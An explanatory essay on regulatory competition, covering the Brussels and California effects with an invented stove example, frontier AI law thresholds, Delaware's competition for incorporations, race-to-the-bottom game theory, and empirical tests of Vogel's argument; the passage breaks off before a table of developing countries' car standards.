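# Regulatory competition and the race to the top in technology regulation

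## How one jurisdiction's rules affect another's

Regulatory competition occurs when governments set rules with other governments' rules in mind, because firms, capital or customers can move between them. It can lead to a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to attract or keep firms and all end up with weaker rules than they want, or to a race to the top, in which standards rise across jurisdictions. David Vogel, a political scientist, named the upward pressure that a large, strict market puts on its trading partners' standards the "California effect". Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, calls the spread of EU rules through the market, without a treaty, the "Brussels Effect".

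Both names now come up in debates about artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Act and newer laws in California, New York and Illinois put duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. Such laws might spread abroad, drive companies away, or give way to a federal law. Each outcome has its own mechanism, but people often confuse them. In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf complains that writers use "the Brussels effect" loosely for any route by which EU standards reach companies or governments elsewhere. An invented case helps to distinguish these routes.

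### One rule, four results

Suppose Northland, a large and rich country, bans the sale of new wood stoves that give off more than 3 grams of smoke an hour. Its neighbour Southland allows 6. A company that sells stoves in both countries makes only a 6-gram model, which it can no longer sell in Northland.

A stove maker might respond to Northland's limit by leaving. It would then lose its Northland customers, which could be a small loss or a ruinous one depending on how many of its stoves they buy. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, point to the size of the EU market as a reason for AI companies to build a compliant product and stay. If enough companies do leave, Northland's government may loosen the limit to win them back. Even if no company leaves, a credible threat to do so puts pressure on a government to lower its standards, as Holzinger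 and Knill (2004) point out in *Competition and Cooperation in Environmental Policy*.

Or the company might sell a 3-gram stove in Northland and keep selling the old one in Southland. Only Northland's air would then get cleaner.

The company might also sell the cleaner stove in both countries, depending largely on which option costs less. Suppose the cleaner stove costs $40 more to make, and the company sells 10,000 stoves a year in Southland, where nobody will pay extra for less smoke. Selling only the cleaner stove then costs an extra $400,000 a year. If a second production line, with its own testing and paperwork, costs $600,000 a year, the company saves money by selling only the cleaner stove, and Southlanders get cleaner stoves than their law requires. If the company sells 50,000 stoves a year in Southland, the extra cost rises to $2 million, and it keeps both versions. The $600,000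 is the cost of differentiation, which is what a firm pays to keep separate versions of a product or practice for separate jurisdictions.

Finally, Southland's parliament might enact the 3-gram limit itself, perhaps because companies lobbied for it. A firm that has already switched to clean stoves would like rivals that sell only in Southland to bear the same expense, and *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) describes exporters who lobby their home governments for that reason. Siegmann and Anderljung also list motives that have little to do with companies' costs. A government may expect a foreign rule to be well made and to suit its own aims, or a large trading partner may reward adoption through trade rules. Southland could therefore copy the limit before any manufacturer had changed its stoves.

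A single rule can produce all of these results. One company may leave the market, another may sell a separate version there, and a third may change all its products and then lobby for a similar law elsewhere.

### Rules on products and rules on production

Northland's limit is a product rule, which governs what sellers may offer in a market, wherever the goods come from. Stoves made in Northland and Southland must meet the same limit before a Northlander can buy them, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rule by moving its factory, only by forgoing sales in Northland. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, makes the general point that capital can go elsewhere when rules become burdensome, but consumers stay put, so companies that want their custom have to follow the rules of the market where those consumers live.

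Now suppose that Northland leaves stoves alone and instead orders the foundries that cast stove iron to fit filters to their chimneys. This is a process rule, which governs how firms make something, and it normally binds them only where they make it. A foundry can move to Southland, do without the filter and ship the same iron back. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, quote the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's explanation that steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel made with the most expensive emission controls. Buyers therefore have no reason to prefer the cleaner steel, and customs officers cannot tell which steel is which. In a similar example from Holzinger and Knill, filters raise the cost of making steel, domestic producers become less competitive against foreign ones that don't have to fit them, and their government is tempted to lower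 its standard to the foreign level.

Product and process rules also divide industry differently. Holzinger and Knill argue that where product standards differ, companies in strict and lax countries alike want a common standard, because separate ones split the market. Whether the common standard is strict depends a good deal on whether the strict country can keep out goods that don't meet its own. If a trade agreement obliged Northland to admit 6-gram stoves, its manufacturers would face cheaper, dirtier imports, and its government would face pressure to relax its standard, even though the rule concerned a product. Differences in process rules don't split the market, so companies in lax countries gain nothing from a common standard.

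Some rules govern how a product is made but also affect foreign producers who want to sell it in the regulated market. The European Community's ban on leg-hold traps, which Vogel and Kagan class as a process standard, concerned how trappers caught fur-bearing animals. It put pressure on Canada and the United States because their exporters wanted to keep their access to the European fur market. Parts of AI law work the same way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that places one of the most powerful models on the EU market has to evaluate it and protect it against theft, even if the company is established outside the EU. These duties govern how a developer works, but they depend on where the model is sold, so a developer cannot avoid them by moving its laboratory.

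### Market pressure, copied laws, long-arm laws and treaties

A de facto effect occurs when firms follow a jurisdiction's rule in places where it does not legally apply, as when the company sells 3-gram stoves in Southland, where the law allows 6 grams. A de jure effect occurs when other governments model their own rules on that jurisdiction's, as when Southland's parliament adopts the 3-gram limit.

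To find a de facto effect, a researcher has to look at what companies do for customers whom the strict rule does not protect. Finding a de jure effect means reading statutes and tracing where the drafters got them. Either effect can occur without the other. Bradford argues that other states often don't formally copy EU rules, and that much of global business follows those rules even where states keep their own laws.

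A third category is extraterritorial law, which legally binds conduct abroad. Suppose Northland's statute allows fines against any company, anywhere, whose dirty stoves reach a Northland buyer. A Southland factory that cleans up the stoves it ships north is then obeying a law that applies to it. A de facto effect could appear only in the stoves it makes for Southlanders. Greenleaf notes that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, imposes obligations on companies outside the EU for actions with effects inside it. The AI Act has similar provisions. An American developer that documents a model in order to sell it in Europe is therefore complying with EU law. The law has an effect beyond its legal reach if the developer also gives customers in Brazil a protection that only EU law requires.

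Greenleaf uses "de jure" for both extraterritorial law and copied statutes, reasoning that both are legally binding. Bradford, and later Siegmann and Anderljung, use the term only for copied statutes. The narrower definition is more useful because it distinguishes a government that extends its own law from one that changes its law after looking at another's.

Governments can also agree on a common standard, which is negotiated harmonisation. Holzinger and Knill define this strictly as states changing their policies because membership of an international institution legally obliges them to. Northland and Southland might sign a treaty that fixes the limit at 4 grams, a figure neither would have chosen alone. Each state must consent, and Bradford observes that treaties are hard to conclude when states disagree about the benefits of a global standard, and hard to enforce afterwards. The advantage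 is that international agreements can cover production as well as products, as Vogel and Kagan point out. A treaty could therefore require filters on Southland's foundries, which demand for clean stoves would not bring about.

Two countries can arrive at similar laws in several ways, so little can be inferred from the similarity alone about how it arose. Vogel and Kagan cite four ways listed by the political scientist Colin Bennett: officials may copy what others have done, policy specialists may share ideas across borders, governments may harmonise their laws through international regimes, or outside interests may press for the change. Two governments may also have faced the same problem and independently chosen the same remedy.

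### Federal floors and ceilings

In a federation, federal law can displace the laws of the competing states. The effects of this displacement, called preemption, depend on whether the federal rule sets a minimum standard (a floor) or a maximum (a ceiling).

If Northland and Southland were states in one federation, the federal legislature could set a 5-gram limit as either a floor or a ceiling. A floor guarantees a minimum of protection, so it would displace Southland's 6-gram rule but leave Northland's stricter 3-gram rule in place. A ceiling would displace both rules, and manufacturers could sell 5-gram stoves in every state. (The terms refer to the level of protection, so a stricter rule is "higher" even though it allows fewer grams.) According to ChangeLab Solutions, the US Clean Water Act works as a floor because it displaces state pollution standards weaker than the federal one and permits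 more protective ones. Buzbee (2007) writes in *Asymmetrical Regulation* that legislators who choose a floor seem to want to minimise risk, while those who choose a ceiling seem to worry about excessively strict regulation.

The federal legislature could go further and forbid all state limits on stove smoke without setting one of its own, leaving manufacturers with no limit anywhere. State rules can spread under a federal floor because Northland can still set a stricter limit, which companies may apply everywhere and other states may copy. A federal ceiling would prevent Northland from setting that limit, though a company that has already retooled may keep making clean stoves for a while out of convenience.

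### Frontier AI models

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to do tasks ranging from writing to programming. Laws usually identify such models by training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to build the model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) explains that they use this number because it correlates with capability and risk and is easier to measure than the other inputs, though *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The EU presumes that any model above 10²⁵ operations matches the most advanced ones.

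### What "top" means

Here, a race to the top means a move toward stricter rules. (Scholars of company law use the phrase for competition that improves the law, whether or not it becomes stricter.) Holzinger and Knill measure this by average strictness, so standards move upward when the average rises. Standards converge when their standard deviation, a measure of spread, falls. They can move upward without converging. Suppose three countries with limits of 3, 6 and 9 grams change them to 1, 4 and 9. The average limit falls from 6 to about 4.7, so the rules are stricter overall, but the standard deviation rises from about 2.4 to 3.3.

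Limits set in grams are easy to compare, but many rules are not, and Holzinger and Knill warn that it can be hard to tell which end of a policy is the top. The EU's threshold covers more AI models than Illinois's does, but Illinois requires annual audits by independent outsiders, which California and New York do not, according to Mondaq. It is not obvious whether a law that covers many developers is stricter than one that requires more of a few.

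A stricter rule is not always better. A 1-gram limit could make new stoves so expensive that households keep their old ones, and the air gets worse. For AI, a lower threshold brings more models under supervision. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected that 165 models would have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, compared with 81 for 10²⁶, and warned that growth on this scale could strain regulators and put excessive burdens on developers. If a rule spreads, a badly chosen threshold spreads with it, which is why Siegmann and Anderljung urged European legislators to take special care over the design of the AI Act.

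## Competition for mobile firms and the race to the bottom

Some scholars argue that American states' competition for company registrations pulls them towards weak rules. This is called the "Delaware effect", and Vogel named the California effect in contrast to it. Both ideas build on a theory that starts with residents moving between towns.

### Residents who choose between towns

Governments can't easily charge each user for public goods such as policing. If officials instead ask residents how much policing they want and tax them accordingly, a resident does best to understate the amount and let others pay. Tiebout (1956) argued in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* that people reveal what they want from local government by where they live. A family that cares about schools picks a suburb that spends heavily on them, and a golfer might prefer one with a municipal course. If there are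 enough towns, local spending comes close to what residents would have bought in a market.

The result needs seven assumptions:

- People can move freely.
- They know what each town taxes and provides.
- They have many towns to choose from.
- Jobs don't restrict their choice. (Tiebout supposes that everyone lives on dividends.)
- No town's services help or harm its neighbours.
- Each town has an ideal size, because something in it is fixed. If 13,000 residents need 500 yards of beach and the town has 600, its population can't double.
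- Towns below their ideal size try to attract residents, and towns above it try to lose them.

Tiebout knew that real towns don't meet these conditions. Moving costs money, and the more it costs, the worse the match between residents and towns. A town with poor law enforcement also harms the towns around it, and Tiebout accepted that large spillovers of this kind could justify handing some services to a higher level of government.

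The argument is weaker when firms choose where to locate. Residents have to breathe the air of the town they pick, but a factory owner may live hundreds of miles away, so the owner's choice shows which rules suit the factory but little about which rules suit its neighbours. When people need jobs, the town also has a reason to give the owner what the owner wants.

### Delaware and the market for company law

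American companies can very cheaply change which state's corporate law governs them. Kahan (2023) explains in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited* that a company may incorporate in any state, wherever its headquarters are, and the law of that state then governs its "internal affairs", such as the duties that managers owe to shareholders. To switch states, a company normally merges into a subsidiary that it owns in the new state. The board has to recommend the merger and holders of a majority of the shares have to approve it, but the company doesn't have to move any offices or factories.

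Delaware has won most of this business. More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. The franchise taxes that companies pay to stay incorporated in Delaware, together with related fees, typically bring in 25% to 30% of the state's general revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware's *The Corporate Capital*.

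William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that states' pursuit of company registration fees had debased corporate law. Managers have great influence over where a company registers, so a state that wants the fees writes rules that managers like, and other states loosen their own rules to keep their companies. Cary called this a race to the bottom and wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

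Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had left out the investors. If Delaware's law let managers take a company's money for themselves, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies, which would then find it harder to raise capital than rivals under better law. A low share price would also attract a buyer for the company, who might dismiss the managers. Managers therefore have reason to choose law that investors value, and a state that wants registrations has to supply it. Roberta Romano defended a similar view in *The State Competition Debate in Corporate Law* (1987). She argued that Delaware can credibly promise to maintain good company law because it depends so heavily on the fees.

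*Federalism and the Corporation* (Bebchuk 1992) argues that each side is right about different rules. If a rule raises the value of the company and shifts little value between managers and shareholders, both want it and competition tends to produce it. But when a rule shifts a lot of value, as do rules on managers' dealings with their own company, managers may prefer a version that favours them even if it lowers the share price somewhat. Takeover rules are a particular problem for Winter's argument, which relies on the threat of hostile takeover to discipline managers, because a state can attract managers by removing that threat. *Federalism and Takeover Law* (Bebchuk and Ferrell) argues that states did roughly this, giving managers more room to resist bids than even the commentators most in favour of resistance had endorsed.

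The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Kahan reports that share prices generally rise by about 1% when a company announces a move to another state, which fits Winter's view. But shareholders have to approve these moves, so the studies show little about managers who keep a company where it is because the local law protects them. Robert Anderson and Jeffrey Manns studied mergers, which put one company's assets under the law of another company's state. They found no measurable difference in returns between acquisitions that moved assets into Delaware and those that moved assets out. Kahan also thinks the two camps are closer than they appear, since prominent defenders of competition agree that managers often choose takeover defences that lower the firm's value.

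Kahan and Ehud Kamar had argued earlier, in 2001 and 2002, that only Delaware was seriously competing. Because of how their taxes worked, most states had little to gain from attracting registrations, and no other state had built an equivalent of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani thought that rivals had given up because investors and lawyers already knew Delaware's law, and Delaware could quickly copy any improvement. Kahan and Kamar put more weight on state politics, which meant that serious competition could still emerge. Nevada had already found a niche, raising its maximum franchise tax from $85 to $11,100 in 2003 and attracting companies that wanted very lax law.

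### Texas, Nevada and Delaware's response

Competition between states grew stronger after Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla in early 2024. Tesla moved its registration to Texas, which opened a specialised business court that September. In 2025 Texas also let companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026) describes the law's first big test, a suit by a Southwest Airlines shareholder who owned 100 shares and objected to the end of free checked bags. A federal court dismissed the case. Nevada also passed a company-friendly statute on the business judgment rule, under which courts generally defer to directors' decisions.

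Delaware's legislature responded in 2025 with SB 21. The law limits shareholders' access to company records they might use in a lawsuit and narrows the definition of a controlling shareholder, according to Daily Journal's *Delaware Fights to Keep its Corporate Crown Amid the Rising 'DExit' Trend* (2026). The state's Supreme Court upheld it in February 2026. Other states offered managers more protection, some companies left, and Delaware then gave managers more protection too, which is close to what Cary's theory predicts. But Delaware did not match every offer. It prohibited charter clauses that force shareholders to take claims to private arbitration, while Texas and Nevada permit them, according to Akin's *Is It Time To DExit?*.

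Few companies have left Delaware. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) found that the state had a net loss of 11 large public companies between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2025, after a net gain of four in the previous two years. Mondaq's *Reincorporation Considerations* counts about 60 public companies that changed their legal home after January 2024. Roughly half of them left Delaware, and about 30% moved to it. Moves to Texas have since increased. Daily Journal reported in May 2026 that ten companies had moved there that year, more than in all of 2025. Yet Delaware gained 334,461 new business entities in 2025, over 15% more than in 2024, according to its Division of Corporations.

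Companies choosing where to incorporate for the first time may be a bigger concern for Delaware. Its share of companies listing on the stock market fell from over 80% in 2022–2024 to 75% in the first half of 2025, according to Analysis Group. Texas and Nevada don't account for the whole decline. A Delaware official quoted in Spotlight Delaware's *Why Should Delaware Care?* (2026) said that most newly listed companies that incorporated elsewhere in 2025 chose foreign jurisdictions, especially in the Caribbean.

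Whether shareholders lose from this competition probably depends on who holds the votes. Dell's shareholders approved a move to Texas in June 2026, but A&O Shearman point out that Michael Dell and the investment firm Silver Lake had enough votes to guarantee the result. Two months earlier, shareholders of Texas Capital Bancshares had rejected a similar move after the two main firms that advise investors on voting opposed it. Both results fit Kahan's analysis, in which managers with large shareholdings can push through a move that suits them, while institutional investors at other companies can block a bad one. ExxonMobil attributed its move from New Jersey to its Texas headquarters and workforce, and did not complain about New Jersey's law.

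The election of a Democratic governor in Texas, Gina Hinojosa, in November 2026 may change the contest again. *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), a Bloomberg column in Newsday, predicted a setback for the technology magnates who had pushed for laws that favor management.

### A two-state game

Pollution rules differ from company law in two ways. Weak pollution rules mostly harm residents, who have no shares to vote or sell, and a factory can't escape a strict one by filing papers to incorporate elsewhere.

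An invented example shows when competition would still drag such rules down. Two identical states, East and West, each choose a strict or a lax pollution rule, and two plants then decide where to locate. If the rules match, each state gets one plant. If they differ, both plants go to the laxer state. A strict rule is worth 10 to a state's residents, and each plant is worth 12 to the state that gets it. East's payoff comes first in each cell:

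| | West strict | West lax |
|---|---|---|
| **East strict** | 22, 22 | 10, 24 |
| **East lax** | 24, 10 | 12, 12 |

If West is strict, East gets 22 by staying strict and 24 by relaxing. If West is lax, East gets 10 by staying strict and 12 by relaxing. So East relaxes no matter what West does, and West reasons the same way. Both end up with 12 when they could have had 22. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the legal scholar Engel identifies as the classic basis for the belief in a race to the bottom.

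Now suppose a plant is worth only 8. If both states are strict, each gets 18, and a state that relaxes its rules alone gets 16. If the other state is already lax, staying strict brings 10 and relaxing brings 8. Each state does better by staying strict in either case, so both do.

In general, suppose a plant is worth *P* and the strict rule is worth *R*. If the rival is strict, relaxing yields 2*P* and staying strict yields *P* + *R*. If the rival is lax, relaxing yields *P* and staying strict yields *R*. In both cases, relaxing is better if a plant is worth more than the rule (*P* > *R*).

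The least realistic simplification is that a plant always goes to the laxer state. Real plants also need workers, land and customers. If a laxer rule had only a one-in-four chance of drawing away the other state's plant, the expected gain from relaxing would be a quarter of *P*, and neither state would relax unless a plant were worth more than 40. The game also assumes that the number of plants is fixed, that all smoke stays in the state where it is produced, and that the strict rule is worth 10 even to a state with no plant to regulate. The states also choose only once. If they chose every year, each might stay strict for fear that the other would match any relaxation.

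### Revesz's challenge

Fear of a race to the bottom helped shape American environmental law. Graham (1998), in *Environmental Protection & the States*, recalls that when Congress laid the foundations of that law in the early 1970s, the idea that states would cut corners to attract business was a powerful argument for national action.

Richard Revesz, a legal scholar, attacked the race-to-the-bottom argument in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992). We normally think that competition between sellers is good for buyers, and Revesz saw no reason to presume that competition between states for industry is harmful. A state that accepts dirtier air in exchange for jobs may want the jobs more than cleaner air. Revesz relied on a model from *Economic Competition among Jurisdictions* (1988), by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab.

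In one model of this competition, people live and work in one of many small jurisdictions, and capital goes wherever it earns the most. When a jurisdiction allows more pollution, capital there becomes more productive, so more capital arrives and wages rise. Because residents get both the higher wages and the dirtier air, a government that represents them will relax its standard only until the extra income no longer makes up for the extra pollution, which is also where a national planner would stop.

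The two-state game comes out differently because a state there gains 12 from every plant it takes. In Oates and Schwab's basic model, investors receive everything that the last unit of capital adds to output, so a state gains nothing by luring that unit from a neighbour. This changes if the state taxes capital. Residents then allow pollution up to the point where

*v* = *m* + *t* × *k*

Here *v* is what residents would pay to avoid one more unit of pollution, *m* is the output that unit adds with the existing capital, *t* is the tax rate on capital, and *k* is the amount of capital the unit attracts. Suppose one more unit of pollution adds $5 of output and attracts $100 of capital, which the state taxes at 2%. Residents will accept $7 of harm in exchange. But $2 of their gain is tax revenue that another state has lost, so the country as a whole gets $5 of output for $7 of harm. Oates and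 Schwab concluded that jurisdictions that have to tax capital set standards that are too lax. How far their model supports Revesz therefore depends on how states raise money and whether state governments represent their residents.

Revesz also argued that federal pollution rules wouldn't end a race if there were one, because states would compete on something else instead, such as taxes or worker safety. In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, Revesz (1997) treats pollution that crosses state lines as a separate problem from a race. A state can have strict standards for its own air while its factories send smoke into the next state through tall chimneys near the border. That may call for federal law, but for reasons unrelated to competition for industry.

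Among legal scholars, Engel objected that the case for harmless competition had little empirical basis. Swire noted an older argument for federal control, that national politics may protect the environment better than state politics. It was especially persuasive around 1970, when many people thought the states had failed badly. If the argument is right, state governments don't weigh jobs against clean air as their residents would, and Oates and Schwab's result no longer follows. Revesz answered in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997) that the game-theoretic models can produce rules that are too strict as well as too lax. For instance, two states might each set a very strict standard, hoping that a dirty plant will go to the other.

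### Whether states relax pollution rules to match rivals

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that American air, especially in cities, was already improving rapidly before the federal government took control in 1970. This is evidence against the claim that every state was cutting its standards. A weaker race to the bottom could still have happened, because a state may tighten its rules less than its residents want for fear of losing factories.

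A more direct test is how a state responds when its competitors change course. A race to the bottom requires states to follow laxer rivals down but not stricter ones up. In *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (2006), Neal Woods found roughly this pattern in the enforcement of surface mining rules, with states easing off when their enforcement was stricter than their competitors'. David Konisky studied a wider set of rules in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007), covering air, water and hazardous waste between 1985 and 2000. He found that states did respond to their competitors' enforcement, but without the downward bias that a race to the bottom requires.

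Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet found a bias towards stricter policy when they studied what industry in each US state spent on controlling pollution. In *Strategic Interaction and the Determination of Environmental Policy across U.S. States* (2002), they report that states tended to follow neighbours that were already strict, while lax neighbours had little effect.

All three studies cover years in which federal law already set many minimum standards, so they can't show how far states would have lowered their own standards without those minimums. They do show that states pay attention to one another. Mining enforcement is the best evidence here for a downward race, but it would be a mistake to extend that result to pollution rules in general.

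## Vogel's California effect and its tests

In the two-state game, a strict rule could only cost a state its factories. Vogel (1995), in *Trading up*, described a different situation, in which foreign firms meet a strict product rule to keep their customers and then want the same rule at home. Vogel returned to the argument in a 1997 article, "Trading Up and Governing Across". It has five premises:

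1. A large, rich market adopts a strict product rule and turns away goods that break it.
2. Foreign firms that sell there pay to comply, because leaving would cost them more.
3. Once they have paid, they would gain from having the same rule at home.
4. They join environmental or consumer campaigners in asking their own government for it.
5. The government agrees, and its standard rises towards that of the large market.

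The California effect is named after California's car emission standards, which other states tightened their own rules to match (Saikawa 2013, *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*). Vogel accepted that economic integration can force standards down, but thought the upward pressure had usually been stronger, especially on product standards (Perkins and Neumayer 2010, *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*).

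### Meeting the rule or leaving the market

The argument starts from a government's power to keep goods out of its market. According to Perkins and Neumayer, World Trade Organization rules let governments ban imports that fail their environmental product standards. They add that the "large market" could consist of several smaller countries with similar rules.

In 1970 the United States set standards that would cut three pollutants from new cars by 90%. Carmakers didn't yet have the technology, and the government postponed the standards until 1983. But countries that exported cars to America couldn't ignore them. Saikawa reports that Japan tightened its own rules soon afterwards and had them in force by 1978, five years before the United States.

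Saikawa's study of car exports between pairs of countries from 1980 to 2000 suggests that many exporters did not adapt so readily. After allowing for distance, income and other influences on trade, the estimates imply that exports were about half as large when only the importing country had emission standards as when neither country had them. If both had standards, exports were more than twice as large. Strict markets therefore shut out some trade, which gave exporters a reason to comply.

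Some strict rules mainly protect local firms. German law reserved the name "Bier" for drinks made from malt, hops, yeast and water, and banned additives. Brasserie du Pêcheur, a brewery in Alsace, stopped exporting to Germany in 1981 because its beer didn't qualify, even though the German market was large. In 1987 the European Court of Justice held that Germany was unlawfully restricting imports, since drinkers could have learned from labels what they were buying.

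### Why exporters want a law at home

Many writers give a simpler account of California's influence. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, for example, wrote in 2006 that General Motors builds cars to California's standard for the whole country because making a special version for one state costs more. In this account, a strict rule spreads without any other government acting.

Vogel's mechanism is different, as Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022). In Vogel's account, firms that had to meet a strict standard in one place lobbied for it in others. He doesn't suggest that California's rules led carmakers to redesign the cars they sold in states without similar rules. Vogel's California effect is therefore a de jure effect that begins with market pressure, while Goldsmith and Wu describe a de facto effect.

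The stove example shows why a firm might lobby for a standard that it wouldn't adopt on its own. Suppose a Southland company already makes 3-gram stoves for export to Northland, at a cost of $240 each. A local rival makes 6-gram stoves for $200, and Southlanders won't pay extra for less smoke. If the exporter sold only clean stoves at home, it would lose customers to the rival, so it keeps a dirty model for the home market.

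If Southland adopts the 3-gram limit, the rival has to learn to make clean stoves, and its first ones cost $260. The exporter can drop its dirty model and make more of the clean one, which lowers the cost to $230. The exporter then has a $30 advantage, whereas before the law it had a $40 disadvantage.

Perkins and Neumayer describe both of these gains for carmakers, and two obstacles to selling cleaner cars when no law requires it. Cleaner cars cost more to make, so competitors that only meet the legal minimum can charge less. Advanced engines and catalytic converters also need better fuel, and refineries mostly improve their fuel when governments require it.

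Carmakers share some technology across borders. An engine designed for a group of countries will usually meet the strictest country's standard, so it may run cleaner than the law requires in the others. But manufacturers generally choose catalytic converters to suit each country's rules, because the more efficient ones are much more expensive.

The two mechanisms also leave governments with different amounts of control. If a rule spreads simply because making two versions costs too much, Southlanders get Northland's stoves whatever their parliament wants. Frankenreiter argues that this can leave both firms and customers in the laxer country worse off than under local standards. If the rule spreads through lobbying, Southland's parliament can still refuse it.

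### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, with American bans on Sunday alcohol sales in mind. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The phrase now describes any alliance between campaigners who want a rule on principle and firms that profit from it, even if the two sides never meet.

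Vogel titled a chapter of *Trading up* "Baptists and bootleggers in the United States". Saikawa notes that the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre later applied the idea to American firms subject to environmental rules at home. Those firms sided with environmentalists because they feared foreign competitors that didn't have to follow the same rules. In Vogel's California effect, the firms that profit are exporters that have already met a foreign standard.

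Germany's campaign for cleaner cars in the 1980s is a good European example of the California effect. As Germans grew more worried about acid rain, their government pressed the European Commission for stricter emission standards across the European Community. Germany's carmakers exported heavily to the United States, so they were already building cars that could meet tougher limits. Perkins and Neumayer explain that bringing European standards closer to American ones gave these carmakers an advantage over some European rivals, at least for a while.

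After the United States set its 1970 standards, Germany and Britain, Europe's two large car exporters, proposed that Europe adopt them too. France, which sold few cars in America and had much less to gain, vetoed the proposal, and Europe wrote more moderate standards of its own, according to Saikawa. The governments' positions matched their carmakers' export interests, as Vogel's argument predicts.

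The alliance that eventually produced common European car standards had wider aims than Germany's. Ballor (2023), in *Liberal Environmentalism*, traces the negotiations through the archives of European institutions. Officials wanted a single market for cars, and many carmakers wanted common rules so that they could produce on a larger scale and compete on equal terms. Ballor concludes that foreign competition and the wish for a single market contributed more to the agreement than environmental principle did. The resulting standards were a compromise between the greenest countries and those protecting their national manufacturers.

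Ballor also describes the standards as trade protection, meant to favour European firms and restrict foreign producers' access. So the carmakers had two commercial reasons to support stricter rules, only one of which appears in Vogel's argument. Ballor's sources aren't enough to fully separate the two. The carmakers' association has no public archive, so Ballor relied on its correspondence with European officials, and companies may give officials more flattering reasons than they discuss among themselves.

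### Why governments agree

China is the most detailed case of a developing country following this path. Until the early 1990s, its carmakers produced almost entirely for Chinese buyers, and their few exports went mainly to developing countries without emission standards, so they had little reason to build cleaner cars. That changed in the mid-1990s as more countries adopted standards.

Saikawa interviewed 18 managers in the car industry, along with researchers, local officials and professors. The interviews showed that firms with cleaner technology had lobbied the central government to adopt European standards. The government did so in 2000, despite strong opposition from domestic firms.

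Besides responding to the lobbying, the government also wanted cleaner air and a more advanced car industry, and it acted once it was confident the standards wouldn't harm that industry. It had some leverage over foreign carmakers too, which could own no more than half of a joint venture and had to get at least 40% of their parts from local firms. Exporters' support may have helped the government do what it already wanted to do.

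The pattern extends beyond cars. Germany was the leading buyer of Indian leather goods, and its restrictions on certain chemicals led India to ban their import and production, according to research by Meenu Tewari and Poonam Pillai that Perkins and Neumayer cite. Some critics argue, however, that multinational companies have at times tried to stop developing countries from tightening their rules.

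### California's influence on pollution spending

Cases like these can show that Vogel's mechanism sometimes works, but not how often. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked for California's influence on the other states. They model yardstick competition, in which voters judge their own government by comparing it with others.

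One test of whether California leads other states used data on the cost of controlling pollution between 1977 and 1994. Millimet (2014), in *Environmental Federalism*, describes the two measures behind this line of research. One compares what a state's factories spent on pollution control with the amount expected from its mix of industries. The other divides actual spending by the state's manufacturing output. If California were a leader, other states should have responded unusually strongly to changes in its figures.

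Fredriksson and Millimet found "at best a minor role for California" in influencing other states, and even its immediate neighbours didn't seem to use it as a guide. The method could detect influence between states, because in their companion study, described earlier, they found that states followed neighbours that were already strict.

But this is a poor test of Vogel's argument, because what a factory spends on filters depends mostly on process rules. An Ohio steelmaker without filters loses no sales in California, so it has no reason to meet California's rules or to want them in Ohio. If Vogel is right, we should therefore expect little or no California effect in these data.

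The study does count against the broader claim that California leads other states on environmental policy in general. Fredriksson and Millimet presented it as a test of how general the state's leadership was, and that leadership seems to have been fairly narrow. But compliance spending is an imperfect measure of how strict rules are. If two states had identical rules, the one whose factories could comply more cheaply would look laxer.

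Fredriksson, List and Millimet concluded that studies of a single policy may underestimate how much states react to each other. They examined environmental policy, taxes and public spending together and found, for instance, that a state tended to lower its pollution standards when neighbouring states spent more.

### ISO 14001

In *Racing to the Bottom?* (2006), Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski tested whether trade pulls standards upward, using ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for managing a company's environmental impact. A certified company has to set targets, assign responsibility for them and check its progress, but the standard sets no limit on pollution. They followed certifications in 108 countries over seven years and found that companies were more likely to adopt the standard if companies in their country's main export markets had done so.

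The spread of ISO 14001 through trade supports the idea that exporters adopt their customers' standards. It also complicates the distinction between product and production standards, because ISO 14001 concerns how a company operates. A foreign buyer can require its suppliers to be certified even when customs officers cannot tell how the goods were made.

But no government had to change its laws for ISO 14001 to spread, so the study doesn't test the last two premises of Vogel's argument, that firms lobby and governments respond. Perkins and Neumayer also point to a growing body of research finding that private environmental codes do little or nothing to improve their members' environmental performance, so more certificates may not mean less pollution.

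### Car standards in developing countries

Studies of car emission standards come much closer to what Vogel had in mind, because they concern public rules on a heavily traded product. Most developing countries with such standards have followed the EU's numbered series. The EU's carbon monoxide limit for petrol cars fell from 2.72 grams per kilometre under Euro 1, which took effect in 1992, to 1 gram under Euro 4 in 2005.

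Perkins and Neumayer graded developing countries' standards in 2008 from 0, for nothing as strict as Euro 1, to 4, for Euro 4. They then measured how much each country exported to strict markets:

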